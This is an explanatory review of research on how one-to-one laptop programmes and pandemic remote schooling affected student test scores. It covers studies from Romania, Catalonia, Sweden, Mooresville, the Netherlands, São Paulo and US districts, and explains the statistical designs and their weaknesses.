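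The Romanian vouchers raised computer ownership by more than 50 percentage points, according to the NBER's study summary, *Home Computers and Human Capital*. Children in winning families had significantly lower grades in maths, English and Romanian. They did significantly better on a test of computer skills, and there was some evidence of a gain on the kind of visual pattern test used in Peru. Lower grades alongside higher cognitive scores suggest that the computers changed how children spent their time or effort rather than what they were able to do. Malamud (2019) later argued that children do not necessarily choose activities that build their skills, so parents need to supervise their use of technology.

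The design fails if families can arrange to land just under the cutoff, if another benefit starts at the same income, or if the true relationship is curved and the researcher fits straight lines. Families were unlikely to be able to place themselves under the cutoff, because they were ranked and it depended on everybody else's income. A more practical weakness is that the children themselves reported the maths and Romanian grades that the two economists present on VoxEU, and school grades depend on teachers' judgement as well as on knowledge. The estimate also applies only to poor families near the cutoff. Children whose parents could easily afford a computer might have reacted differently.

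### Catalonia: when schools volunteer

In autumn 2009 the Catalan government offered laptops, wireless connections and digital whiteboards to secondary schools, and planned to replace printed textbooks with e-books. It paid half the price of each laptop and parents paid the rest. It presented the scheme, eduCAT, at a meeting of headteachers and accepted schools in the order they signed up, as far as the budget allowed. About a quarter of first-year secondary students took part in the first year and 36% in each of the next two, and then the government ended the scheme.

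Mora, Escardíbul and Di Pietro, in *Computers and students’ achievement*, had test scores for 175,493 students from the end of primary school and the end of compulsory secondary school, about four years later. Scores from two points in time would suit difference-in-differences, but the participating schools failed the parallel trends check, so they used matching instead. They compared each participant with up to 30 non-participants of the same age and sex in schools of similar size, type and social background.

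In Catalonia, scores fell by 0.20 to 0.22 SD in Catalan, Spanish, English and maths, or about three points on a 100-point scale. This is the most negative main result in this literature. Boys' scores fell more than girls' in the three languages. The 2018 journal article gives the same range.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the calculation, though. For Catalan, the raw gap between participants and others was −0.12 SD. When Mora and colleagues adjusted for the type of school, the gap shrank to −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Matching on the two rounds of tests also gave about −0.03, but adding a separate constant for each school gave −0.22. Almost every estimate is negative, so a benefit looks unlikely. But one change to the model makes the estimate seven times larger, so the results are poor evidence that the harm was large.

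Matching also cannot adjust for differences that nobody recorded. The schools that joined were more often public, larger and more disadvantaged, and their students arrived with slightly lower scores. Headteachers who signed up quickly may also have been more energetic, or more worried about falling results. To check for such differences, Mora and colleagues surveyed the schools about teacher training, technology spending and curriculum changes, and 693 of 1,008 replied. Adding the answers to the analysis left the estimate almost unchanged.

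### Sweden: schools that start at different dates

Swedish schools adopted laptops gradually, and often a single principal made the decision. Hall and Lundin (2023), in *Teaching, technology and test scores*, asked every school with grades 4 to 6 in 26 municipalities when it had started giving each pupil a laptop or tablet. They linked the replies to the national test results of 56,862 pupils in 270 schools, and compared schools that had started with schools that had not yet done so.

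The main estimates of the effect of each semester with a personal device are 0.004 SD in maths, 0.015 in Swedish and 0.002 in English, each with a standard error of about 0.009. Pupils who got a device had it for 2.5 semesters on average, so the total effect is about 0.01 SD in maths and 0.04 in Swedish. None of these results is statistically significant. Hall and Lundin also found no effect when they reran the analysis as if each programme had begun one, two or three years earlier, as parallel trends would imply. The comparison schools had computers too, so the estimates compare heavy with moderate use.

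Such checks do not catch the flaw that Baker and colleagues warn about in older regressions for staggered rollouts. The standard version includes a constant for each school and another for each year, and estimates a single effect of having laptops. Here is an invented example with two schools whose scores would never have changed without laptops.

| Average score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
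| School A (laptops from year 2) | 500 | 502 | 508 |
| School B (laptops from year 3) | 500 | 500 | 502 |

Suppose laptops raise scores by 2 points in their first year and by a total of 8 points by their second, and school A gets them in year 2 and school B in year 3. Between years 1 and 2, school A gains 2 points and school B gains none, so comparing them gives the correct first-year effect of +2. Between years 2 and 3, school B gains 2 points. The regression uses school A as the comparison group because its laptop status has not changed. But school A gains 6 points that year as the effect of its laptops grows, so the comparison gives 2 − 6 = −4. The regression averages the two comparisons and estimates an effect of −1, even though laptops raised scores at both schools.

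If the effect had stayed at 2 points, school A would have scored 502 in year 3, the second comparison would also have given +2, and the regression would have been right. Goodman-Bacon is one of the economists who exposed the problem. Callaway and Sant'Anna's remedy compares adopters only with schools that have not yet adopted or never do, which would leave just the +2 for year 2.

Hall and Lundin tried both methods on the same question, whether pupils ever had a personal device:

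| Effect of ever having a device (SD) | Standard regression | Only waiting or never-adopting schools as comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.007 | 0.051 |
| Swedish | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| English | 0.010 | 0.040 |

The maths estimate rose about sevenfold, even though just over half the schools never adopted and so provided clean comparisons in the standard version too. The new figure has a standard error of 0.038, so it is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 0.12 SD. "No important effect" is a fair summary of the Swedish evidence, but a modest gain in maths remains possible.

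Two gaps in the data could matter. About 70% of the schools replied to the first survey, and fewer than half replied to both surveys. Hall and Lundin also left out the 8% of pupils who had a device from the start of fourth grade, because some parents might have picked a school for its laptops. These pupils had the longest exposure, but including them gave similar results.

*A laptop for every child* (2019), from IFAU, the institute that employs Hall and Lundin, summarizes an earlier study of grades 7 to 9 in the same municipalities. That study also found no average effect, but maths results were worse among students whose parents had less education. In the younger grades, only children of well-educated parents gained, in Swedish and English. Both results suggest that laptops increased inequality, though the gains in the younger grades were only 0.012 to 0.015 SD a semester and marginally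 significant.

### Mooresville: one district against its neighbours

The most encouraging result from these programmes comes from one American school district with about 5,800 students. Mooresville, north of Charlotte, gave a laptop to every student from grade 4 to grade 12 in two steps, in August 2008 and August 2009. Hull and Duch (2017), in *One-To-One Technology and Student Outcomes*, compared Mooresville's test scores in grades 4 to 8 with those of districts in neighbouring counties, before and after the laptops arrived. Early effects were modest. After four to five years, maths scores had risen by 0.15 to 0.17 SD relative to those districts, and reading scores had risen by less.

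They chose the neighbours partly to avoid contamination, and confirmed that none of these districts had a large laptop programme of its own. They could not confirm this for all of the more than 100 districts in the state, so they treated the results as lower bounds when they used the whole state as the comparison.

Mooresville was the only treated district, so the effect of strong new teachers or a better maths textbook there would be counted as an effect of the laptops. Including more Mooresville students would not fix this, because they all share the same district. The gains appeared several years after the laptops, which left time for such causes to play a part. According to The Hechinger Report's *Putting an ed tech darling in context*, by 2013 reading scores were back in line with those of neighbouring districts and only maths remained ahead, by a fairly modest amount.

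Other American studies report better results than the European and Latin American ones, partly because their comparisons are weaker. Hull and Duch describe an evaluation in Maine that found writing scores a third of a standard deviation (SD) higher two years after the state gave laptops to seventh and eighth graders. It compared scores before and after, with no comparison group. A California study with positive results had only 54 students in its laptop group. A stronger study, of 21 Texas schools, found gains in maths of 0.16 SD after two years and 0.20 SD after three, but none in reading.

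A large body of research on laptop programmes used neither experiments nor the designs described above. Hall and Lundin cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Zheng and colleagues for this research. Many of the studies found that students with laptops did better, several found no difference and a couple found that they did worse. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, so it can only be as good as their comparisons. Selection bias may explain the positive results.

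### Why the results range from harm to modest gain

| Programme | Who decided to take part | What came with the device | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | Government, for all public schools | Internet, optional teacher courses | Maths +0.04 SD per year (−0.14 to +0.22) |
| Romania | Government, by family income | A voucher towards a home computer | Lower grades, better computer skills |
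| Catalonia | Headteachers who signed up first | Internet, whiteboards, e-books | −0.20 to −0.22 SD, near −0.03 in other versions |
| Sweden | Schools and municipalities | Varied; some had extra money | Maths +0.05 SD (−0.02 to +0.13) |
| Mooresville | The district | Teacher training, new teaching methods | Maths +0.15 to +0.17 SD |

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from imprecision and differences in method. The plausible ranges for Uruguay and Sweden overlap, and the smaller Catalan estimates lie close to both. The results for Romania and Mooresville are harder to reconcile with each other, and their different circumstances probably matter.

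The estimated effects of laptop programmes include the loss of whatever the laptops replaced. In Sweden, some schools received extra money for devices, while others had to save on teachers or materials. The estimated effect on Swedish scores per semester was +0.029 SD in schools with extra money and −0.011 SD in schools without, and the estimates for maths and English showed the same pattern. The gap in Swedish is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it is only suggestive. In Romania, the computers went into homes, where they competed with children's other afternoon activities. Mooresville paid for its programme, which cost about a dollar per student per day, by closing its computer labs and spending less on printed textbooks, calculators and maps. Its scores still rose.

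Software and teaching are the usual explanation for the difference between Mooresville and the other programmes. This is plausible, but no study here tested it. Mooresville spent a year testing its network and training teachers before the first laptops arrived. Many teachers then had students watch lessons at home and do exercises in class. In Uruguay, two thirds of pupils said they mainly used the laptop in class to search the internet. Most headteachers there reported that fewer than half their students could connect at once, yet 86% believed the laptops had improved learning. Hull and Duch had no data on which Mooresville teachers used the new tools, so they could not separate the effect of the training from that of the laptops or anything else the district did.

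More use is not always better, even with suitable software. Hall and Lundin cite an experiment by Bettinger and colleagues in which a small amount of computer-assisted homework raised scores and a large amount had no effect or lowered them. Giving each pupil a laptop pushes schools towards heavier use.

Length of follow-up explains less of the difference between programmes' results than Mooresville suggests. Mooresville's gains took about four years to appear, and The Hechinger Report quotes Hull on the adjustment period that schools go through with any new programme. But Catalan students took their final tests about four years after getting their laptops and did no better as a result, and ten years of results from Peru's lottery showed no gain. The Swedish pupils had laptops for 2.5 semesters on average, which was too short for an effect as slow as Mooresville's to appear.

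When schools volunteer for a laptop programme, comparing them with other schools can give a biased result, as in Catalonia, where the schools that joined were already different. Even an unbiased estimate may not apply to schools that didn't volunteer. The Mooresville district wanted laptops, planned for them and rebuilt its lessons around them. If its gain is real, a minister who sends the same machines to schools that never asked for them should still expect a smaller one, and Uruguay is the better guide.

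Schools that have not given every student a device are also becoming scarce. Half of American schools had done so by 2016, according to Education Next's *Logged In, Tuned Out*, so neighbours without such programmes, which Hull and Duch relied on for comparison, would soon have been hard to find. Most of the remaining schools then adopted devices during the pandemic. In a national survey that Hall and Lundin cite, 42% of US district leaders said their elementary schools had a device for every student when the pandemic began, and 84% said so a year later.

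## School closures in the Netherlands and São Paulo

When schools closed in March 2020, whole countries moved to remote lessons within weeks. Unlike in Sweden and Uruguay, there were no schools still waiting their turn to compare against, so researchers had to build a comparison from old test records. The Netherlands and the Brazilian state of São Paulo had unusually good records because both tested students more than once each school year, which let researchers measure progress within a single year.

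### The Netherlands: eight weeks between two tests

Dutch primary pupils take national tests in maths, spelling and reading in January or February and again in June. In 2020 the schools closed on 16 March and reopened on 11 May, so all eight weeks of remote lessons fell between the two tests. For *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021) used results from 2017 to 2020 for about 350,000 pupils aged 8 to 11, from 15% of the country's primary schools. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which left them less room to choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

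Their method was difference-in-differences, with earlier years as the comparison group:

effect = (June 2020 − winter 2020) − (June − winter, average of 2017 to 2019)

They expressed scores as percentiles, a pupil's rank out of 100 in the national distribution. They also adjusted for the number of days between the two tests and for an existing trend of year-to-year improvement in pupils' progress.

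Pupils lost 3.16 percentile points, or 0.08 SD, which would move a child in the middle of the ranking to about the 47th percentile. The raw gaps were smaller, from 0.76 points in spelling to 2.15 in maths, so the adjustments matter. The adjustment for the trend matters most, and without it the loss shrinks to 2.51 points. Engzell and colleagues kept it because leaving it out produced spurious gains when they pretended that the closures had happened in an earlier year. They found no detectable effect in that test when they included the trend.

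The researchers calculated that pupils normally gain between 0.30 and 0.40 percentile points a week. At the faster rate, the loss equals 3.16 ÷ 0.40 = 7.9 weeks of learning, almost exactly as long as the schools were shut, which would mean that pupils learned almost nothing at home. At the slower rate it equals 10.5 weeks, which would mean that they went backwards. Some studies put normal progress for the youngest of these children at about twice the faster rate, in which case remote lessons would have been about half as effective as ordinary ones. The loss of 0.08 SD is much more certain than the popular version of the finding, that children learned nothing at home, because the popular version depends on the assumed rate of normal progress.

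The Netherlands was close to a best case for remote learning. It had the world's highest rate of broadband access, the government had helped to get devices to homes, and the closure lasted only eight weeks. Poor connections therefore probably don't explain most of the loss. But the short closure also gave teachers little time to learn how to teach remotely. Losses varied between schools, from nothing to 10 points or more.

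Children with better-educated parents lost 3.07 points, and the rest lost about 4.3, or 40% more. Comparing siblings within families widened the largest gap to 60%. The better-educated group includes every child with at least one parent educated beyond lower secondary school, which is 92% of pupils. The figures therefore can't show differences within the middle class, such as between the children of electricians and the children of lawyers.

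Poor results in June might also reflect nerves or a lack of practice at sitting tests. Engzell and colleagues checked this with a short timed test of reading words aloud, which requires no knowledge of the curriculum. Scores on it fell by 1.19 points, compared with 3.16 on the main tests. If nerves or lack of practice had caused the whole drop, both should have fallen by similar amounts. Most of the loss therefore looks like missing knowledge, although part of it may have been temporary.

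The Dutch government soon announced an €8.5 billion recovery package, which drew partly on the study's early findings, according to the University of Oxford's *Children learned ‘little or nothing’ during school closures, despite online learning*. Schools used some of the money for catch-up programmes. *Effective remediation programs for vulnerable students to overcome learning loss* reports that pupils' scores rose by 0.05 SD after they took part.

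### São Paulo: separating remote lessons from the pandemic

The average state school in São Paulo stayed closed for about 35 weeks in 2020. The state taught mainly through free-to-air television, along with an online platform that did not use up families' mobile data and printed material that they collected at the school gate. Children may learn little during closures because remote lessons are poor, but also because their parents have lost income or someone at home is ill. *How much did children really learn with remote classes during the pandemic?* tries to separate these causes, using records for every student in grades 6 to 12 of the state's own schools. It makes several comparisons, each of which removes a distortion that the previous one leaves in.

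Scores were 0.65 SD higher at the end of 2020 than at the end of 2019, but this simple comparison is weak evidence that remote schooling improved learning. Students took the 2020 exams at home, had two days instead of a couple of hours, and were tested on a simplified curriculum. Weaker students were also more likely to skip them. The state's long-running SARESP exam showed a decline a year later. The regional news site J1 Diário reported that the average maths score in the final year of high school had dropped from 276.6 to 264.6, the worst result in 11 years.

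A fairer comparison was possible because schools closed at the very end of the first quarter of 2020. Students had spent that quarter in classrooms but took its exam at home, like every later exam that year. The researchers could therefore measure progress between two home exams and subtract the progress students made over the same months of 2019:

effect = (fourth quarter 2020 − first quarter 2020) − (fourth quarter 2019 − first quarter 2019)

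Students fell 0.32 SD behind, learning only 27.5% of what they would have learned in person. Together these figures imply that scores still rose between the two exams, by about 0.12 SD in 2020 compared with the usual 0.44 SD. Students made 40% of their normal progress in Portuguese and only 20% in maths.

This works only if taking the exam at home inflated scores equally in both quarters. The true loss was larger if students got better at finding answers online as the year went on, and smaller if examiners marked leniently in the first quarter, when schools had just shut. Teachers did mark coursework leniently that quarter, and their grades bunched just at the pass mark. But external examiners marked the standardised tests, and those scores show no such bunching.

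The estimate still compares a pandemic year with a normal one. To see how much illness mattered, the researchers compared the state's 645 municipalities and found that losses were no larger where COVID-19 had caused more cases or deaths, so local illness is unlikely to be the main cause. This comparison cannot detect the effects of anything that affected the whole state equally, such as general anxiety or the closure of sports clubs and libraries.

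The most useful comparison came late in the year, when some municipalities let schools reopen. From November, high schools there could hold classes in person. Middle schools could offer only optional activities, such as remedial help, and their classes stayed remote. This allowed a triple-differences estimate, which compares two differences-in-differences:

effect = (change in high schools − change in middle schools, where schools could reopen) − (change in high schools − change in middle schools, elsewhere)

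Suppose, in an invented example, that high school scores rose by 6 points and middle school scores by 4 in the municipalities that reopened schools, while elsewhere they rose by 3 and 2. The estimated effect of reopening is (6 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 1 point. Subtracting the middle school gain removes the effect of local conditions shared by both groups, and subtracting the gap in the other municipalities removes whatever else was different about high schools at the end of that year.

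| Comparison in São Paulo | Difference in test scores |
|---|---|
| End of 2020 against end of 2019 | +0.65 SD |
| Progress during 2020 against progress during 2019 | −0.32 SD |
| Permission to reopen high schools, for at most five weeks | +0.02 SD |

The gain from reopening was 0.023 SD, or at least 0.005 SD for each week of classes. Students had lost about 0.009 SD a week under remote lessons, so the two rates are of the same order of magnitude. The reopening figure is an intention-to-treat effect, because the researchers knew which municipalities allowed reopening but not which schools reopened. Middle school scores did not improve in the municipalities that allowed reopening, which makes it less likely that those places were recovering faster anyway.

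This is the best evidence from either country that remote teaching itself held students back, because everyone in the comparison was living through the same pandemic. It also indicates that the losses did not come only from the chaotic switch to remote lessons in April. Most of the loss appeared in the first remote quarter, but going back to the classroom still helped after eight months, when teachers and students had had time to adjust. The comparison cannot confirm the whole 0.32 SD, because five weeks of classes at the end of the year are a small sample of what open schools would have achieved from April.

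Two of the researchers later followed the same students in *The lasting impacts of remote learning in the absence of remedial policies* (Lichand and Doria, 2024). They found that students who had spent longer in remote lessons did not catch up with those who had returned earlier, although municipalities that ran remedial programmes recovered faster.

### How many students left school?

São Paulo state automatically re-enrolled every student for 2021, so the researchers could not count dropouts directly. They treated a student as at high risk of dropping out if she had no grade in either maths or Portuguese for a quarter. Remote learning raised the share of such students by 6.2 percentage points, a 365% increase from a base of under 2%. The researchers suggested that actual dropout might therefore have risen from 10% to 35%.

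The 6.2-point increase is better supported than the 35% dropout rate. In 2019, a little over 60% of students with both grades missing failed to enrol the next year. If the additional students with both grades missing in 2020 had left at the same rate, they would have raised the usual dropout rate by about 4 points, to around 14%. Reaching 35% requires assuming that other kinds of dropout, which missing grades do not capture, grew roughly in proportion.

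Official records cannot establish how many students dropped out. *Panorama Educação Básica 2023* (2024), compiled by Brazil's education ministry (MEC), puts dropout from the state's public high schools at 2.5% between 2020 and 2021, but automatic re-enrolment hid anyone who had stopped attending. Re-enrolment is less likely to inflate completion figures. The share of the state's 19-year-olds who had finished high school fell from 85.7% to 79.9% between 2020 and 2021, according to Todos Pela Educação's *Panorama da Educação Básica* (2022). That 5.8-point drop is serious for a single year, but it is far from 25 points and does not measure yearly dropout.

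### The average across countries

Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell combined 42 studies from 15 countries in a 2023 meta-analysis. Students lost about 35% of a normal year's learning, according to the University of Oxford's *More than one third of year's learning lost in pandemic*. The deficit appeared early in the pandemic and then neither grew nor closed. *The impact of Covid-19 on student achievement* (Di Pietro, 2023) gives the average loss in Betthäuser and colleagues' analysis as 0.14 SD. Di Pietro's own meta-analysis of 39 studies from 19 countries found a loss of 0.19 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.32.

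Di Pietro describes his figure as just over half a school year. "A third" and "a half" differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about how much students learn in a normal year, so the SD figures are better for comparison.

The Dutch loss of 0.08 SD is below both averages and the São Paulo loss is well above them. One would expect this, since schools closed for eight weeks in the Netherlands, a rich country, and for 35 weeks in São Paulo, in middle-income Brazil. Di Pietro judged both studies to have a low risk of bias, a rating he gave to only a minority of the studies he reviewed.

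His test of whether the studies differ by more than chance gave the highest possible value, which means they were measuring different effects. The average therefore doesn't describe any particular school system. It also leans towards the United States and the United Kingdom, which supplied about 71% of the estimates that Betthäuser and colleagues used.

The pooled figure also doesn't isolate the effect of remote teaching. Most of the underlying studies compare students tested during the pandemic with students tested before it, so the average combines the effects of school closures, lockdowns, illness and family hardship. Engzell, who worked on both the Dutch study and the meta-analysis, has said that lockdowns and economic uncertainty probably reduced children's ability to learn, on top of the effect of the closures. A minister can use the pooled figure to see how far behind students are,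 but deciding whether to buy an online learning platform requires evidence like that from the São Paulo reopening, or from the later comparisons of American districts that stayed remote for different lengths of time.

### Does "learning loss" measure missing school rather than technology?

Critics can object that even a perfect estimate of remote schooling's effect would rest on the wrong comparison. The studies compare remote lessons with classroom lessons, which were unavailable in April 2020. Students would otherwise have had no lessons, and compared with that, the technology may have helped them.

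Neither study can test this, because neither had a group of students who stayed at home without any lessons. Engzell and colleagues offer a rough comparison with earlier research on school holidays, which estimated a loss of 0.001 to 0.010 SD per missed school day. Dutch pupils lost about 0.002 SD a day. This is near the bottom of the range, so remote lessons may have prevented some of the loss, but they may also have prevented none. Trials of phone tutoring during the closures provide better evidence, because families in their comparison groups received no phone tutoring.

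The São Paulo reopening isolates the choice governments faced once schools could open, which was whether to teach in person or remotely. The two options differed in more than technology, because reopened schools also gave students a timetable, classmates and an adult who noticed when they stopped working. Brazilian students reported studying for less than two and a half hours a day during the closures, which limited how much any software could teach them.

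*Neglecting Students’ Socio-emotional Skills Magnified Learning Losses During the Pandemic* (Lichand, Christen and van Egeraat, 2020) reports a randomised trial in the state of Goiás, where some high school students received text messages meant to motivate them and help them manage their emotions. The messages prevented 7.5% of the learning losses in maths and 24% of those in Portuguese. This suggests that some of the loss came from how schools ran remote learning rather than from remote learning itself.

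The objection therefore holds against reading 0.32 SD as the effect of educational technology. The figure measures the effect of replacing a whole school with television, an online platform and worksheets. The Dutch result supports the narrower conclusion that good access to devices and broadband was not enough to keep children learning at the normal rate.

### Students who skipped the tests

Not every student took the tests. If mostly struggling students stayed away, those tested would do better than the whole population, and the studies would understate the learning loss. The bias would run the other way if mostly strong students were absent.

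In São Paulo the missing students were more often poor, non-white and low-achieving. The researchers dealt with this partly by following the same students through the year, so that a weak student's absence could not change the average between the two exams. They also gave more weight to students from groups that were less likely to take the exam, which hardly changed the estimate. If students of a certain background had a 50% chance of taking the exam, for example, each one who took it counted twice, to stand in for one who did not.

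Weighting assumes that absent students progressed like tested students with similar recorded characteristics. This assumption fails if, for example, the absent students were absent because they had started working. If a fifth of students went untested and learned nothing in 2020 while the others gained 0.12 SD, the average gain would fall to about 0.10 SD and the loss would grow from 0.32 to 0.34 SD. If the untested fifth had instead made normal progress, which is hard to believe, the loss would still be about 0.26 SD.

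In the Netherlands too, only some of the returning pupils took the June tests. Those who did resembled earlier years' pupils in sex, parents' education and previous scores. Engzell and colleagues also reweighted the data, limited the analysis to schools where at least 75% of pupils had taken the tests, and compared pupils with their own siblings. None of these checks changed the estimated overall loss much.

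Missing students are a bigger problem for the pooled average. Di Pietro found that vulnerable students were under-represented in several of the studies he combined, including ones from Belgium, South Africa and the United States, so the average probably understates the loss. Results can also be missing for whole schools and municipalities. According to *A reprodução das desigualdades no acesso às estatísticas educacionais*, most Brazilian municipalities and schools without high school results from the national Saeb exam in 2022 had scored poorly in 2019 or had no results then either.

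## Remote schooling in United States districts

Almost every American school switched to remote lessons in the spring of 2020. For the following school year, school districts, which run the local public schools, mostly made their own decisions about when to reopen. Some taught in classrooms from the autumn, others stayed online for most of the year, and many ran hybrid timetables. Neighbouring districts often chose differently, so researchers could compare places with similar experiences of the pandemic but different amounts of remote schooling. They could make that comparison in São Paulo only for the last five weeks of 2020, and could not make it in the Netherlands.

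### Reopening records and state tests

Jack, Halloran and colleagues (2023), in *Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores*, matched state records of how each district taught in 2020–21 with the pass rates of pupils in grades 3 to 8 on state maths and English tests. Their data cover 11 states. Between 2019 and 2021 the average pass rate fell by 12.8 percentage points in maths and 6.8 in English. To estimate how much remote teaching contributed, they fitted an equation of this form:

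pass rate = β₁ × (share of year in person) + β₂ × (share of year hybrid) + district constant + area-by-year constant + other controls

The district constant controls for permanent features of a district, such as its wealth. The area-by-year constant controls for changes that affected a whole area in 2021, such as job losses or closed businesses. The regression is therefore a difference-in-differences between nearby districts, and β₁ is the gap between a year in classrooms and a year online.

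In fully in-person districts, pass rates fell 13.4 points less in maths and 8.3 points less in English than in fully online districts. Hybrid teaching reduced the loss by about 7 points in maths and 5 to 6 in English. These figures were similar whether Jack and colleagues defined an area as a state, a county or a commuting zone, which is a group of counties where people live and work.

The 13.4-point estimate is larger than the average fall because it compares two extremes, and most districts lay between them. Districts in Virginia, which had the most online teaching of the 11 states, spent an average of only 39% of the year fully online. The records also show only what districts offered, and families in an open district could sometimes still choose online lessons. The estimate is therefore an intention-to-treat effect, and the effect of attending in person was probably larger.

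### Why the working paper had smaller numbers

Two years earlier, Halloran, Jack and colleagues (2021), in a working paper also called *Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores*, estimated the advantage of in-person schooling at 10.1 points in maths and 3.2 in English. Both pairs of figures still circulate. Much of the difference arises because the working paper compared in-person districts with hybrid and online districts combined.

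| Version | In-person year compared with | Maths (points) | English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main estimate | Hybrid and online together | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| 2021, hybrid separated | Online only | 12.7 | 5.2 |
| 2021, without Virginia | Hybrid and online together | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 2023, published | Online only, same commuting zone | 13.4 | 8.3 |

Separating hybrid from online teaching closes most of the gap in maths and less than half of it in English. The rest closed when the researchers made several changes at once: they dropped Florida and Nevada, added Mississippi, adjusted for how many pupils had enrolled and taken the tests, and replaced each district's own trend line with comparisons inside the same area.

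That last change matters because of Virginia, which had the least in-person teaching and whose maths pass rate fell by about 32 points, far more than any other state's. The working paper compared districts across state lines, so anything else that lowered scores throughout Virginia counted as an effect of remote schooling. Excluding Virginia reduced the maths estimate from 10.1 points to 4.0. Virginia had also changed its maths pass mark in 2019 and its reading pass mark in 2021. Statewide changes like these distort the published estimate less, because it compares Virginian districts only with one another.

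Every version also relies on pass rates, which change only when pupils cross the pass mark, so the same loss of learning can produce falls of different sizes. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.1 SD lowers a pass rate of 50% by about 4 points and a pass rate of 90% by about 2. The published figures are therefore a good guide to the direction of the effect but only a rough guide to its size.

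### Following individual students

Goldhaber, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *The Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction During the Pandemic*, avoided pass rates by using the scores of 2.1 million students in nearly 10,000 schools. The students took the same test, from the non-profit provider NWEA, in the autumn of 2019 and again in the autumn of 2021. The researchers worked out how much progress similar students had made between 2017 and 2019 and subtracted it:

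loss = actual score in 2021 − score expected from the 2019 result and the progress of 2017–19

To check for earlier trends, they also included each school's 2020–21 teaching mode in the model for 2017–19, before it could have had any effect. They found small differences and removed them from the estimates.

In schools that were hardly ever remote, students lost about 0.17 SD in maths whether the school was rich or poor. This is about twice the Dutch loss of 0.08 SD, but the American figure includes the effects of the spring 2020 closures and of pandemic stress. In schools that were remote for more than half of the year, students lost about 0.26 SD if few of their schoolmates were poor and 0.44 SD if many were. The working paper's introduction gives these losses as 0.30 and 0.46 SD. The American Economic Association's *Unequal growth in learning* (2023), a summary of the journal article, also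 gives 0.26 and 0.44 SD.

Goldhaber and colleagues then split up the extra loss of high-poverty schools, which averaged 0.168 SD in maths across all schools.

| Source of the extra loss in high-poverty schools | SD |
|---|---|
| Their students' race and earlier scores | 0.030 |
| Extra loss even in person | 0.002 |
| More time in remote or hybrid teaching | 0.051 |
| Larger loss for the same time | 0.085 |

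High-poverty schools spent about 5.5 more weeks online than other schools, but half of the achievement gap between rich and poor schools arose because the same amount of remote teaching harmed learning more in high-poverty schools. In reading, the gap also widened somewhat where classrooms stayed open. The researchers suggest that reading depends more on help at home, which the pandemic disrupted everywhere.

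The harm also differed between groups, which violates strong parallel trends, the assumption that every group would respond alike to the same dose of remote schooling. Compared with a year in person, a full year online lowered maths achievement by about 0.20 SD in low-poverty schools and about 0.36 SD in high-poverty schools. Districts with more poor, Black and Hispanic students opened less, and comparing poor districts that stayed online with richer ones that opened would overstate the losses the richer ones avoided. Goldhaber and colleagues reduce the problem by estimating the effect separately for schools at each level of poverty.

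### Reasons to doubt the district comparisons

Districts that opened had higher pass rates before the pandemic and were in counties that voted more Republican in 2020, so the choice to open was not random. Illness is an unlikely explanation for the results, because districts with more COVID-19 cases were more likely to have open classrooms. Closed businesses and cancelled activities are harder to rule out. Places that kept schools shut tended to restrict other things too, and controlling for the local area removes only the effect of restrictions that neighbouring districts shared. Goldhaber and colleagues acknowledge that family stress may have both lowered scores and persuaded officials to keep schools closed.

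Missing students are a problem here too. The share of pupils who took the state tests in 2021 ranged from 72% in Colorado to 97% in Mississippi, according to Jack and colleagues' online appendix, and participation fell more in districts with more online teaching. Halloran and colleagues estimated that in-person schooling had a maths advantage of 4.0 points, excluding Virginia. This shrank to 0.5 points when they assumed the absent pupils were one standard deviation stronger than average, and grew to 6.9 when they assumed the pupils were weaker by the same amount. State reports indicate that most absent pupils came from lower-scoring groups, so the larger figure is more plausible. In the NWEA data, about a quarter of students had no second score.

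Even so, the two studies agree fairly well. In a district where half the pupils normally pass, a 13.4-point fall in the pass rate corresponds to a loss of roughly 0.34 SD. That is within the range of 0.20 to 0.36 SD that Goldhaber and colleagues attribute to a full year online, although they used a different test and mostly different states. Remote teaching probably caused much of the gap between districts, but it did not cause the whole decline, because students in open schools also lost 0.17 SD.

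These estimates came too late to guide most of the recovery money. The federal government gave education agencies $190 billion and committed the last of it in the spring of 2021, before anyone knew how much learning students had lost. It allocated most of the money by poverty. High-poverty districts that had stayed open lost about 15% of a year's learning and received aid worth about a third of their annual budgets. Low-poverty districts that had taught mostly online or in hybrid form lost more, 27% of a year's learning, but received aid worth less than 15% of their budgets.

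### Losses inside a district

Fahle, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *School District and Community Factors Associated With Learning Loss*, extended the comparison to about 7,800 districts in 41 states. They put every state's results on a common scale, on which one unit is about one grade level, or a year's progress. The average district lost 0.49 grade levels in maths between 2019 and 2022. Losses varied widely between districts, with a standard deviation of 0.37 grade levels. If the losses follow a bell curve, about one district in eleven had no loss.

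Losses were larger in poorer districts and in those that stayed remote or hybrid for longer. But within the average district, poor students lost about as much as better-off students, and Black and Hispanic students about as much as white students. In the Dutch data, by contrast, children of less educated parents lost more. The American result suggests that the main causes affected whole districts or communities, and that whether a child had a quiet room and a parent to help was not the deciding factor.

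This result is also hard to reconcile with Goldhaber and colleagues, who found larger losses at poor schools even when they compared schools in the same district. The difference may be partly because many districts are too small to have both rich and poor schools. The state tests were also taken in spring 2022, most of a school year after the NWEA tests of autumn 2021.

Fahle and colleagues looked for other explanations in data on broadband, staffing, unemployment, deaths from COVID-19, and anxiety, and in phone location records of visits to restaurants. Broadband access, disruption to social and economic life, and trust in institutions were all related to the losses. None of them alone explained much of the variation between districts.

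### How the baseline changes the answer

All these studies need an assumption about what would have happened to scores without the pandemic. The simplest is that they would have stayed at their 2019 level. Fahle and colleagues assumed instead that the trend of the previous three years would have continued:

effect = (2022 score − 2019 score) − (2019 score − 2016 score)

Reading scores fell by 0.31 grade levels between 2019 and 2022, but they had already fallen by about 0.21 between 2016 and 2019. Subtracting the earlier decline gives an estimated pandemic effect on reading of −0.10 grade levels, about a third of the 2019–2022 drop. Maths scores had barely moved before 2019, so the same adjustment hardly changes the maths estimate.

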